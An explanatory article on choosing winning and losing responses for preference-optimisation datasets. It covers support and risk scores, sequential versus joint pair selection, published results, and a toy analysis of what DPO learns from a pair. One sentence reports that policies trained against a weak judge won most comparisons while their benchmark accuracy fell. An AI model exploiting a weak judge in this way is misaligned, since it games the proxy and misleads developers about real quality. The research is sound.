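# Selecting winning and losing responses for preference datasets: sequential and simultaneous rules, and what each teaches the policy

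## Preference pairs, and the two scores used to select them

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response is better. The better response is called the winner ("chosen" or "preferred" in some papers) and the other is the loser ("rejected" or "dispreferred"). Developers usually apply the method after the model has learned language from a very large body of text and then learned to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Comparisons are useful at that point because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

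The simplest way to make a preference pair is to sample two responses and have a person pick the better one. Many developers now sample more than two and have a machine score them all. N responses can form N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so six responses give thirty possible training examples, of which most developers keep one or two. They choose these with a selection rule. Some rules are based on how good the responses are, some on how much bad content they contain, and others combine the two by setting a limit on the bad content.

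### From candidate pool to training pair

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly typical procedure, used by the Japanese organisation LLM-jp for its two newest open language models. The developers took most of their prompts from the fine-tuning data and sampled four responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model to form its candidate pool. A second language model, gpt-oss-120b, then scored every response. For most prompts, the score was a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser, with ties broken at random. The developers discarded prompts whose scores were too close together. They also discarded pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other, since a model might learn mostly about length from them. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model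 and 144,131 for the larger.

The model under training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. On-policy sampling draws candidates from the policy itself. The advantage is that the pairs then contain responses the model actually writes. The opposite is training on a fixed set of responses from elsewhere. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "offline" for datasets not collected interactively with the learning model.

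LLM-jp is somewhere in between, because it sampled once, before training, and the policy then drifted from the model that had written the candidates. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws a fresh pool from the current policy at every training step. It also reverses the order, selecting pairs before asking a judge which response is better. This requires fewer labels, but it rules out any selection rule that needs the judge's scores in advance.

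Terminology varies widely between papers. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "off-policy" for a pool sampled all at once from the model that later serves as the fixed reference model in training. Others would call the same pool on-policy, at least for the first update.

The scores often come from a reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and its developers train it on human comparisons so that better responses get higher numbers. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the policy generates the responses and the reward model guides the selection. Instead of a reward model, LLM-jp used a general-purpose language model with a written scoring guide, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge".

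### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

To learn a number from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Suppose that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has some true reward *r\**(*x*, *y*), which nobody observes directly. The probability that a person prefers the first of two responses is then

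$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. Training a reward model means adjusting its parameters until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible under this formula.

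The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has a second stage, which trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here π_θ is the policy, with parameters θ, and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The expectation 𝔼 averages over prompts and the policy's own responses. *D*_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a high β keeps the policy close to the reference.

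Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the reinforcement-learning stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution, in which the policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(*r*/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. Turned around, that solution expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

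$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. What remains contains nothing but the policy, the reference and the pair. Write ρ(*y*) for the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference's probability for the same response. With *y_w* for the winner, *y_l* for the loser and an average over the dataset of pairs, 𝒟, the DPO loss is

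$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Before the first update, the policy and the reference are the same model, so both ratios equal one and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. With β = 0.5, the value in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, the quantity inside σ rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.41. The loss would be the same if the winner's probability halved and the loser's fell to an eighth of its initial value, because the loss depends only on the winner's ratio relative to the loser's. Both probabilities can fall in practice, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) discusses, and a fall in the winner's probability is called likelihood displacement.

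Tang and colleagues show that replacing DPO's logistic loss with a squared error gives IPO, and that replacing it with a hinge function, which is flat once the winner is far enough ahead, gives the core of SLiC. All three methods take a winner and a loser as input, so a selection rule made for one will run with the others. Tang and colleagues' derivations also don't require preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. This matters for pairs from a scored pool because Bradley-Terry assumes the weaker response sometimes wins, which never happens if the developer always picks the top scorer as the winner.

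The scores do not appear in the loss. They affect training only by determining which two texts go into the pair. A winner that scored 9 enters the formula in the same way whether the loser scored 8 or 2, and it makes no difference whether the scores measured helpfulness, accuracy or harmlessness.

### Support and risk

Two kinds of score matter for selection. The support of a response is the measured evidence that it is good. The risk of a response is the measured evidence that it is bad in a way that matters separately. A dull answer has low support and may carry no risk at all. A thorough answer to a dangerous question can have plenty of both. (Mathematicians use "support" differently, for the set of outcomes that have some chance of occurring, and Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write of responses inside or outside the support of the data. "Coverage"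 is a less confusing word for that.)

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give an example of why one score may not be enough. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organised answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal consequences. The first is more helpful and the second is less harmful, so an annotator who must pick one better response has to decide how to weigh the two qualities, and different annotators will decide differently. Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to rank helpfulness and harmlessness independently, and to check each response against 14 categories of harm. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, which measures support. They used the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to train a cost model, which measures risk. Harmful responses should score above zero on the cost model, and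 harmless ones below.

LLM-jp also used two scores, but never on the same prompt, so it never weighed a response's helpfulness against its safety when selecting a pair. The judge scored responses for helpfulness, except on prompts from one safety dataset, where it scored them for safety from 1 to 5. Those prompts supplied 1,193 of the smaller model's pairs, under 1% of the total.

For factual questions, both scores can come from counting claims. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to split an answer into atomic claims (short sentences that each convey one piece of information) and look each one up in a source such as Wikipedia. A claim is supported if a passage clearly confirms it. One measure of support is the number of supported claims. Another is factual precision, the share of the answer's claims that are supported.

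What to count as risk is less obvious. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. If only non-factual claims count as risk, confident but unverifiable claims go unpenalized, but counting every unsupported claim also penalizes true statements that the source omits. Where the evidence comes from a panel of evaluators, support might be the share who approve of a response, and risk the strength of the others' objections.

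These measures are proxies for quality, so a selection rule can only be as good as the scores it uses. When Oh and colleagues trained policies against a deliberately weak judge, the policies often won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting model, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks dropped by over ten points.

### Three selection rules

Write *Y* for the candidate pool, *s*(*y*) for the support of a response and *c*(*y*) for its risk (*c* for "cost"). A support-maximising rule ignores risk. In its usual form the response with the most support wins and the one with the least loses:

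$$y_w = \arg\max_{y \in Y} s(y), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_{y \in Y} s(y)$$

A risk-minimising rule ignores support. The response with the least risk wins, and a response with high risk loses, most simply the one with the highest:

$$y_w = \arg\min_{y \in Y} c(y), \qquad y_l = \arg\max_{y \in Y} c(y)$$

A risk-bounded rule uses both scores. It sets a limit τ on risk and looks for support within that limit:

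$$y_w = \arg\max_{y \in Y,\; c(y) \le \tau} s(y)$$

This last formula determines only the winner. Versions of the rule differ in how they choose the loser, and some apply the limit to the pair as a whole.

These names are descriptive labels, and most of them do not appear in the papers. Papers call the support-maximising rule "best-vs-worst" or treat it as a form of "rejection sampling". *DCRM* (2025) calls it the conventional method and proposes an alternative named "Best of N²". *CoME* (2026) uses a rule that is in effect risk-bounded, but does not name it. When every sampled chain of reasoning reaches the right answer, the winner is the top scorer among those that also pass a check on their intermediate steps.

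Limits on risk are also common outside pair selection. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) restates the training objective of Safe RLHF as maximizing expected reward while keeping expected cost no higher than τ, and lists HC-RLHF, RAD and SafeDPO as later work on the same problem.

Some published rules don't fit the labels well. *MINT* (2026) proposes "min-selection", which uses two scores where higher is better and picks as winner the response whose lower score is highest. This rule avoids responses that fall short on either score, but it doesn't measure risk directly.

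### Six answers to one question

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a scientist, and the policy produces six answers. A checker splits each answer into claims and marks each claim as true or false. True claims count as support, and false claims count as risk.

| Answer | True claims (support) | False claims (risk) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 6 |
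| F | 3 | 4 |

The numbers are invented, but the lengths are realistic. The six answers average a little over ten claims each, and the 500 answers in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) average 9.9. The example is otherwise simpler than real data. No two answers tie on either count, the checker makes no mistakes, and every claim has the same weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong cause of death.

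Even so, the ranking depends on the measure. A has twelve true claims and D has two, but D has higher factual precision, because all of its claims are true and only 60% of A's are. *FactCorrector* also defines factual recall, which rises with each true claim up to a set number *K*. With *K* set at ten, A scores the maximum of 1.0 and D scores 0.2. A user who knew nothing about the scientist would learn the most from A, but would also come away with eight false beliefs.

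The developer has to turn this pool into one training example. Which two answers should form the pair, and which of them should win?

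## Selecting the winner first or selecting both responses together

A developer can choose the two responses in a preference pair one at a time or both at once. Sequential selection fixes one response, usually the winner, and then selects the other. Simultaneous selection scores every ordered pair in the candidate pool and keeps the best one. Both procedures return the same pair under the usual support-maximising rule, but they can return different pairs when the rule depends on how the two responses relate to each other, such as their similarity.

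### Two procedures and their cost

Write *J*(*w*, *l*) for the score of a pair with winner *w* and loser *l*, where higher is better. A winner-first procedure also needs a score *f* for single responses, because at the first step there is no loser yet. It runs as follows:

1. Compute *f*(*y*) for all *N* responses and make the highest scorer the winner, *w*.
2. Compute *J*(*w*, *y*) for every other response *y* that the rule permits as a loser to *w*.
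3. Make the highest-scoring *y* the loser. If the rule permits none, drop the prompt.

The loser-first version is the mirror image. The simultaneous procedure, or joint search, is shorter:

1. Compute *J* for every ordered pair of different responses that the rule permits.
2. Keep the highest-scoring pair. If the rule permits none, drop the prompt.

For a pool of *N* responses, selecting the winner first takes at most 2*N* − 1 evaluations, while searching for both responses together takes up to *N*(*N* − 1). The limits are 11 and 30 evaluations for a pool of six, and 59 and 870 for a pool of thirty.

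The joint search adds substantial work only when each pair needs a fresh evaluation. Once a reward model has scored each response, a support gap is just a subtraction, and the 870 subtractions for a pool of thirty take no noticeable time. The slow part is running the reward model *N* times, which both methods require. A judge who reads two responses side by side, however, would have to make 435 comparisons to cover the same pool.

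Some developers therefore select pairs before paying for labels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) starts with a large pool of responses for each prompt and considers every unordered pair within each pool. It chooses a probability distribution over those pairs, draws a limited number from it, and then collects labels for which response in each pair is better. This is a form of simultaneous selection, although the winner is still unknown when the pair enters the dataset.

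### When both procedures return the same pair

Suppose the objective is a winner term minus a loser term, *J*(*w*, *l*) = *f*(*w*) − *g*(*l*), and the rule permits every pair. Let *w*\* be the response with the highest *f* and *l*\* the response with the lowest *g*, and suppose these are different responses. For any other pair, *f*(*w*) is at most *f*(*w*\*) and *g*(*l*) is at least *g*(*l*\*), so

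$$J(w,l) = f(w) - g(l) \;\le\; f(w^*) - g(l^*) = J(w^*,l^*)$$

No pair scores higher than (*w*\*, *l*\*), so the joint search returns it. Winner-first selection returns it too. Its first step finds *w*\*, and from then on *f*(*w*\*) is a constant, so the best loser is simply the response with the lowest *g*. The same argument works with the loser first. (Ties can produce different pairs, but only with equal scores.)

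With the support gap, *f* and *g* are both the support *s*, so the best pair has the response with the most support as its winner and the one with the least as its loser. *DCRM* accordingly describes the conventional method both as choosing the pair with the largest reward margin and as taking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

The result also holds when *J* is any increasing function of the difference, such as the logistic function σ in the Bradley-Terry model. *J* can also be a positive winner term divided by a positive loser term, since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference. The result still holds when a condition applies to only one role, because the condition only shortens the list of candidates for that role. For example, if the winner in the pool of six biographies may have at most one false claim and the loser may be any biography, both procedures pair B with D.

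If *f* and *g* are the same score, the assumption that *w*\* and *l*\* are different responses fails only when every response ties. It can also fail when a rule uses different scores for the two roles. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such rule, DeltaUCB, which uses upper and lower bounds on each response's reward. It picks the pair with the largest difference between the first response's upper bound and the second's lower bound. For example, three responses might have rewards between 1 and 9, 4 and 8, and 3 and 5. The most uncertain response has both the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound, but it can't be paired with itself. Winner-first selection makes it the winner and gets a difference of 9 − 3 = 6, while the joint search makes it the loser and gets 8 − 1 = 7.

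### The six biographies again

Suppose the developer wants the largest support gap but won't let a response win if it has more false claims than the loser. In symbols, the rule maximises *s*(*w*) − *s*(*l*) subject to *c*(*w*) ≤ *c*(*l*). The condition depends on both the winner and the loser, so the proof no longer applies.

Winner-first selection takes A, which has 12 true claims. But A also has eight false claims, more than any other answer, so no other answer is permitted as the loser and the developer has to drop the prompt. Loser-first selection also fails, because it takes D, which has the fewest true claims (two) but no false ones. Only another answer with no false claims could beat D, and the pool has none.

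The joint search does find a pair. Half of the thirty ordered pairs satisfy the condition, and in four of those the winner also has more support than the loser:

| Winner | Loser | Support gap | False claims (winner, loser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | F | 6 | 1, 4 |
| C | F | 4 | 2, 4 |
| B | C | 2 | 1, 2 |
| B | E | 1 | 1, 6 |

The best pair is (B, F), in which the winner is better on both counts. I expect this kind of failure to be fairly common with long factual answers, since more claims mean more chances to get some wrong.

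Limiting the winner's risk can fix the winner-first procedure. If the winner may have at most one false claim, only B and D qualify, and B has more support. Four answers have at least as many false claims as B, and F has the least support among them, so the result is again (B, F). Any limit from one to seven gives the same pair in this pool because excluding A is enough. A limit of zero is too strict because it makes D the winner, and every possible loser has more support than D.

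The repair can still fail, because the response that looks best alone may have only permitted losers that leave a small gap. If B instead had three false claims and F had two, with the limit set at three, winner-first selection would still take B, but F would no longer be a permitted loser. The best remaining loser would be E, for a gap of one. The joint search would choose C as the winner and F as the loser, for a gap of four.

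The developer can also find the best joint selection without scoring every pair. They try winners in descending order of support, find the best permitted loser for each, and stop when no later winner could improve on the best gap so far. In the original pool, A fails and B gives a gap of six. The next candidate, E, has eight true claims. No answer in the pool has fewer than two, so neither E nor any later candidate can produce a gap above six, and the search can stop after checking ten pairs.

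Replacing the condition with a penalty makes the order irrelevant again. Suppose the developer adds λ points for every false claim by which the loser exceeds the winner. The objective then splits into two parts:

$$s(w) - s(l) + \lambda\,[c(l) - c(w)] = [s(w) - \lambda c(w)] - [s(l) - \lambda c(l)]$$

With λ = 1, each answer's score is its number of true claims minus its number of false ones. B scores highest at 8 and F lowest at −1, so even the procedure that needs less compute finds (B, F). But a penalty doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. With λ = 0.3, A becomes the winner over F, even though A makes eight false claims and F makes four.

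Filters that developers apply after selection raise the same issue. A joint search with LLM-jp's length limit built in could have chosen responses of similar length with a slightly smaller gap, and so kept some of the prompts that the filter removed. Rules that compare factual precision between answers of matched length also have a joint condition.

### Rewarding similar pairs

A joint term can also sit inside the objective. The example in *DCRM* is the distance-calibrated reward margin, which is high when two responses differ a lot in reward and little in anything else:

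$$\mathrm{DCRM}(w,l) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here *r*_Δ is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The edit distance *e*_Δ counts the tokens (words or word fragments) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, and *p*_Δ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference policy. The idea is that a policy learns from every difference between winner and loser, including irrelevant ones such as tone, so a good pair has few irrelevant differences.

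This ratio doesn't split into a winner term and a loser term, because its numerator and denominator each depend on both responses. For example, suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. The first is 500 edits from the third and 400 from the second, and the second and third are 100 edits apart. Ignoring *p*_Δ, the first and third responses score about 0.0009 as a pair, although they have the largest margin. The second and third score about 0.0038, four times as much, but a procedure that starts by choosing the response with the highest reward never evaluates that pair.

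Best-of-*N*² pairing therefore searches all the pairs. The experiments used 60,000 prompts, trained two small Llama models with DPO, and included three baselines. In two baselines, a single model, either the one under training or Mistral-7B, generated five responses, and the original pair had the largest reward margin. In the third, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B generated one response each, and a reward model picked the winner. The scores below are percentage win rates on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard.

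| Trained model | Source of responses | AlpacaEval, original pairs | AlpacaEval, best of *N*² | Arena-Hard, original pairs | Arena-Hard, best of *N*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Itself | 22.36 | 22.41 | 16.67 | 16.07 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral | 15.49 | 17.42 | 10.42 | 10.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma and Mistral | 14.13 | 16.82 | 10.55 | 11.75 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Itself | 22.80 | 24.77 | 18.88 | 20.25 |
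| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Mistral | 19.43 | 21.73 | 16.03 | 16.62 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma and Mistral | 20.01 | 24.53 | 13.61 | 19.17 |

Most scores rose, but the largest gains, in the Gemma and Mistral rows, are the hardest to interpret because the new method could choose among several responses from each model while the original had only one from each. *DCRM* acknowledges in a footnote that this comparison isn't strictly fair. The single-source rows give a cleaner comparison because both methods chose from the same five responses. In those rows, AlpacaEval scores rose by about two points in three cases and hardly at all in the fourth, where LLaMA-2 was trained on its own responses. *DCRM* suggests that those responses were so alike that the largest-margin pairs were close to the best available.

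Selecting for similarity helps little without a difference in quality. When the experimenters removed the reward margin from the formula and selected only for similarity, LLaMA-2's AlpacaEval score fell to 14.81, not far above the 12.57 it had before training.

These results support the new objective, but they are weaker evidence for the joint search, because the old and new methods differ in both what they maximise and how they search. The experiments don't include a method that takes the highest-reward response as the winner and then chooses the loser with the best DCRM against it. If that method did equally well, the full search would be unnecessary.

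*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* uses a second joint objective, developed for personalised writing. It multiplies the support gap by σ(−*ẑ*), a factor between zero and one, where *ẑ* is the margin inside the DPO loss, computed from an earlier or auxiliary model. The factor is close to zero if that model already strongly favours the winner, and close to one if it strongly favours the loser. A pair with a gap of 0.4 and *ẑ* = 2 scores about 0.05, while a pair with half the gap and *ẑ* = 0 scores 0.10. The joint search therefore selects the pair with the smaller gap, because the policy has more left to learn from it.

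The same paper tests the support gap alone, measuring support as word overlap with the user's text. This amounts to pairing the best response with the worst, so the comparison gives some idea of what the joint factor adds. With ten candidates per prompt, the factor improved 10 of 12 scores across four writing tasks, though most gains were small. On the main overlap measure, the score for news headlines rose from 0.251 to 0.264, but the score for abstracts rose only from 0.4478 to 0.4482. Two of the three scores for book reviews fell slightly. The results table gives no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

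### Keeping the best response as the winner

Selecting the winner first takes little computation and always makes the best response the winner. A joint search may choose a weaker winner if it forms a pair that better fits the selection criterion.

*AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) fixes the winner first because it uses several losers for each prompt. Its training loss raises the probability of one response relative to a group of worse ones. With 32 responses and seven losers, there are about 84 million combinations of a winner and a set of losers, which is too many to score. *AMPO* therefore makes the highest-reward response the winner and then offers three ways of choosing the losers.

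The simplest method selects the *k* responses with the lowest rewards, but these may all be bad in the same way. The second method, Coreset, converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the responses into *k* clusters, and selects the lowest-reward response from each. In the biography example, suppose A is the winner, the developer wants two losers, and the clusters separate the long answers from the short ones. The simplest method selects D and F, which are both short. Coreset selects D and C, so the training data also includes a longer answer as a loser.

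The third method, Opt-Select, chooses a set of losers *S* that minimises

$$\sum_{i} e^{\,\bar r - r_i}\, \min_{j \in S} d_{ij}$$

where *r_i* is a response's reward, *r̄* is the average reward and *d_ij* is the distance in meaning between two responses. Every response in the pool adds its distance to the nearest chosen loser, and low-reward responses count for more. The method rests on an assumption that lowering one response's probability also lowers the probability of similar ones, so a few well-placed losers can suppress many bad answers. An exact solver can find the best set, or a cheaper search can start with a random set and swap members while the total keeps falling.

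The formula doesn't include the winner, except to rule it out as a loser, so fixing the winner first sacrifices very little. The difficult joint choice is among the losers, because the value of each depends on which others are already in the set. Gupta and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on AlpacaEval with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ahead of SimPO, which trains on ordinary pairs. But AMPO also uses a different loss function and more losing responses, so the result is weak evidence about the order of selection.

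*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects the winner first and then looks for a loser as close to it as possible. It trains a model to choose ways of rewriting a web page so that AI search engines cite it more. The candidates are combinations of 15 rewriting strategies, such as adding statistics or shortening the text, rather than ordinary answers. For each page, the search tries up to 50 combinations and measures the resulting visibility five times.

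The winner is the combination with the highest average visibility, provided it beats the unrewritten page by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise, the developers drop the example. The loser must be significantly worse than the winner, meaning that the difference between their averages, divided by the standard error of that difference, must exceed 1.86. If the winner averages 30 and another combination averages 27, each with a standard error of 1, the result is 2.12 and the combination qualifies. With an average of 28, the result would be 1.41 and it would not qualify. From the qualifying combinations, the developers choose as the loser the one that differs from the winner in the fewest strategies.

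Both this rule and *DCRM* favour similar pairs, but this rule requires the winner to be the best combination measured. A joint search for the closest significantly different pair could easily select two mediocre combinations that differ in a single strategy. The significance test is probably less strict than it looks, because the highest of 50 noisy averages tends to be highest partly by luck. Sourirajan and colleagues report higher visibility than earlier systems (32.6 against 28.0 for the next best with one of their search engines), but that comparison covers the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of the pair rule.

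### Evidence on the order of selection

No published study appears to compare sequential and simultaneous selection directly with the objective held fixed. The term "sequential" can also mislead, because *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses it for the order in which two policies respond, not the order in which a developer fills a training pair. The paper describes preference optimisation as a "sequential-move game" in which one policy, the Leader, generates a response and the other, the Follower, generates its own after receiving the Leader's.

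The nearest thing to a direct comparison is the set of experiments by Melikidze and colleagues. They collected responses from 30 open-weight models, used several methods to select pairs, and had a language model judge each pair. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO, and separately trained a reward model. Four of the methods differ in how they search:

| Method | How it selects the two responses | Average gain on four benchmarks | Reward-model gain |
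|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | Joint search for the pair whose outcome is most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DeltaUCB | Joint search for the largest optimistic reward gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMinLCB | One response first, then its most threatening opponent | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | Separate random draws for a best and a worst response | 0.127 | 0.312 |

The gains are on a scale from zero to one. The two joint searches, DeltaUCB and MaxMinLCB, have very different gains on the four benchmarks, while DeltaUCB does almost as well as DRTS, which draws its two responses separately. The successful methods choose pairs with a large expected difference in quality. MaxMinLCB tends to compare two strong responses, and Melikidze and colleagues attribute its poor result to the small differences between them.

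Sequential selection doesn't always take less computation than a joint search. MaxMinLCB, as written, evaluates about as many pairs, because it chooses its first response by checking how each candidate would fare against every possible opponent.

When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the two best methods with five random seeds, DRTS averaged 0.114 and DeltaUCB 0.101 on the four benchmarks, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. This modest lead can't be credited to separate selection, because DRTS also adds randomness that DeltaUCB lacks. A fair test would give both procedures the same pools and the same joint objective, and report how many prompts each one dropped. Otherwise, a winner-first procedure might do worse only because it left the policy with fewer pairs to learn from.

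## How the selected pairs determine what DPO learns

The scores never enter the DPO loss, so a selection rule affects training only through which response wins in each pair and how often each pair occurs. A developer might pick (B, F) from the six biographies because B has more true claims and fewer false ones than F. The policy may then learn to prefer accurate biographies, but it may also learn to prefer long ones, because B is also longer than F.

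### The first training step

A log-linear policy is simple enough to show exactly what one pair does. It represents each response by a list of numbers, or features, φ(*y*), and has a list of weights θ, one for each feature. The weights determine how far each response's probability departs from the reference:

$$\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\theta\cdot\varphi(y)}}{Z(\theta)}$$

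Here θ · φ(*y*) is the sum of each weight times its feature, and *Z*(θ) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. All the weights start at zero, which makes the policy equal to the reference. *Z*(θ) cancels from the DPO loss, which for one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot d), \qquad d = \varphi(y_w) - \varphi(y_l)$$

The difference vector *d* is the winner's features minus the loser's. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is βσ(−βθ · *d*) *d*. Since θ starts at zero and σ(0) is one half, the first step is

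$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{\beta}{2}\, d$$

where η is the learning rate. With several pairs, the first step uses the average of their difference vectors, so a pair that occurs twice counts twice.

Suppose the two features are support, the number of true claims, and risk, the number of false ones. B has nine true claims and one false one, and F has three and four, so *d* = (6, −3). The update in effect adds six points to an answer's score for each true claim and subtracts three for each false one. An answer's probability rises if its score is above the policy's current average and falls if it is below. The last column below assumes that the six answers start out equally likely, at 17% each, and that training continues until θ = (0.3, −0.15).

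| Answer | True claims | False claims | Score | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9 | 1 | 51 | 34% |
| A | 12 | 8 | 48 | 29% |
| C | 7 | 2 | 36 | 16% |
| E | 8 | 6 | 30 | 12% |
| D | 2 | 0 | 12 | 5% |
| F | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4% |

B gains the most, as the developer intended, but A gains nearly as much because its three extra true claims add 18 points and its seven extra false ones subtract only 21. D, the one answer with no false claims, falls from 17% to 5%. The policy's average number of false claims rises from 3.5 to 3.9, although the winner had fewer than the loser. The average rises because answers in this pool with many true claims also tend to have many false ones, and training on the pair rewards true claims more strongly than it penalises false ones.

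More training on the same pair would fix this very slowly. The difference vector never changes, so θ keeps moving in the same direction, in ever smaller steps. By the time B was ten times as likely as A, it would be 10¹⁵ times as likely as F, and the steps would have become negligible long before then.

Changing the loser helps much more. The pair (B, E) has the difference vector (1, −5), which gives B the highest score and A the lowest. If the dataset contains (B, F) and (B, E) equally often, the average vector is (3.5, −4), and A's probability barely changes at first. B is the winner in all three datasets, so a rule that specifies only the winner only partly determines what the policy learns.

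### What the toy model leaves out

A real policy has far more than two features, and training changes the features as well as the weights. The policy also generates responses token by token, so it can produce biographies other than the six. The arithmetic above therefore suggests the direction of the first step, but it doesn't predict what a trained language model would do.

Length and style are probably the most important omitted features. B makes ten claims and F makes seven, so adding the number of claims as a third feature makes the difference vector (6, −3, 3). A, which makes twenty claims, then scores 108 to B's 81 and becomes the response that gains the most. Tone, formatting and vocabulary can have similar effects if the winner and the loser differ in them.

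The result also depends on how strongly the policy represents each feature. If the number for false claims were halved, the update to its weight would be halved too. The penalty is the product of the two, so it would fall to a quarter of its previous size, and A would score 66 and B 53.25. This kind of imbalance seems likely in practice, because a language model can detect length easily but can recognise a false date only if it has learned the true one.

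### How often each pair occurs

The toy policy has only two weights, so it can't assign an arbitrary probability to every answer. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that a fully flexible policy learns the same thing from any reasonable mix of pairs only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Otherwise, the result depends on how the pairs are sampled, even with unlimited data.

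In their setting, both responses in a pair are independent draws from a sampling distribution μ, and *P_ij* is the probability that response *i* beats response *j*. Write *h_i* for β times the logarithm of response *i*'s probability ratio, ρ. DPO's optimum then satisfies, for every response *i*,

$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij} = \sum_j \mu_j\, \sigma(h_i - h_j)$$

The left side is the response's average win rate against the opponents it meets, and the right side is the rate that the policy implies. The right side increases with *h_i*, so DPO raises responses in the order of their average win rates. (With uniform sampling, this is the order that the Borda count, a voting rule, would produce.)

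For example, suppose response X beats both Y and Z 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. If the developer samples all three equally and counts a response against itself as half a win, Y averages 60% and X only 57%, so DPO raises Y the most even though X usually beats it. If the developer instead samples X and Y 45% of the time each and Z only 10%, X averages 55.5% and Y 49.5%, and the order reverses. Y did better under uniform sampling because it was compared more often with Z, which it beats by a wide margin.

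When pairs are selected from a scored pool and the higher scorer always wins, they don't follow Bradley-Terry, so the exception never applies to them. Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't strictly apply either, because a selection rule doesn't draw the two responses independently. But there is no reason to expect what DPO learns to depend less on the choice of pairs.

The effects can build up when developers train in rounds and let the current policy supply the next candidates. Chen and colleagues analyse this mainly for IPO, the squared-error relative of DPO, and report the same qualitative behaviour for DPO. Let λ be the share of sampling that comes from the current policy. Let α measure how far the reference follows the policy, from zero for a fixed reference to one for a reference that the developer replaces every round. If three responses beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors,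 each with probability ½ + *a*, the policy keeps oscillating whenever

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

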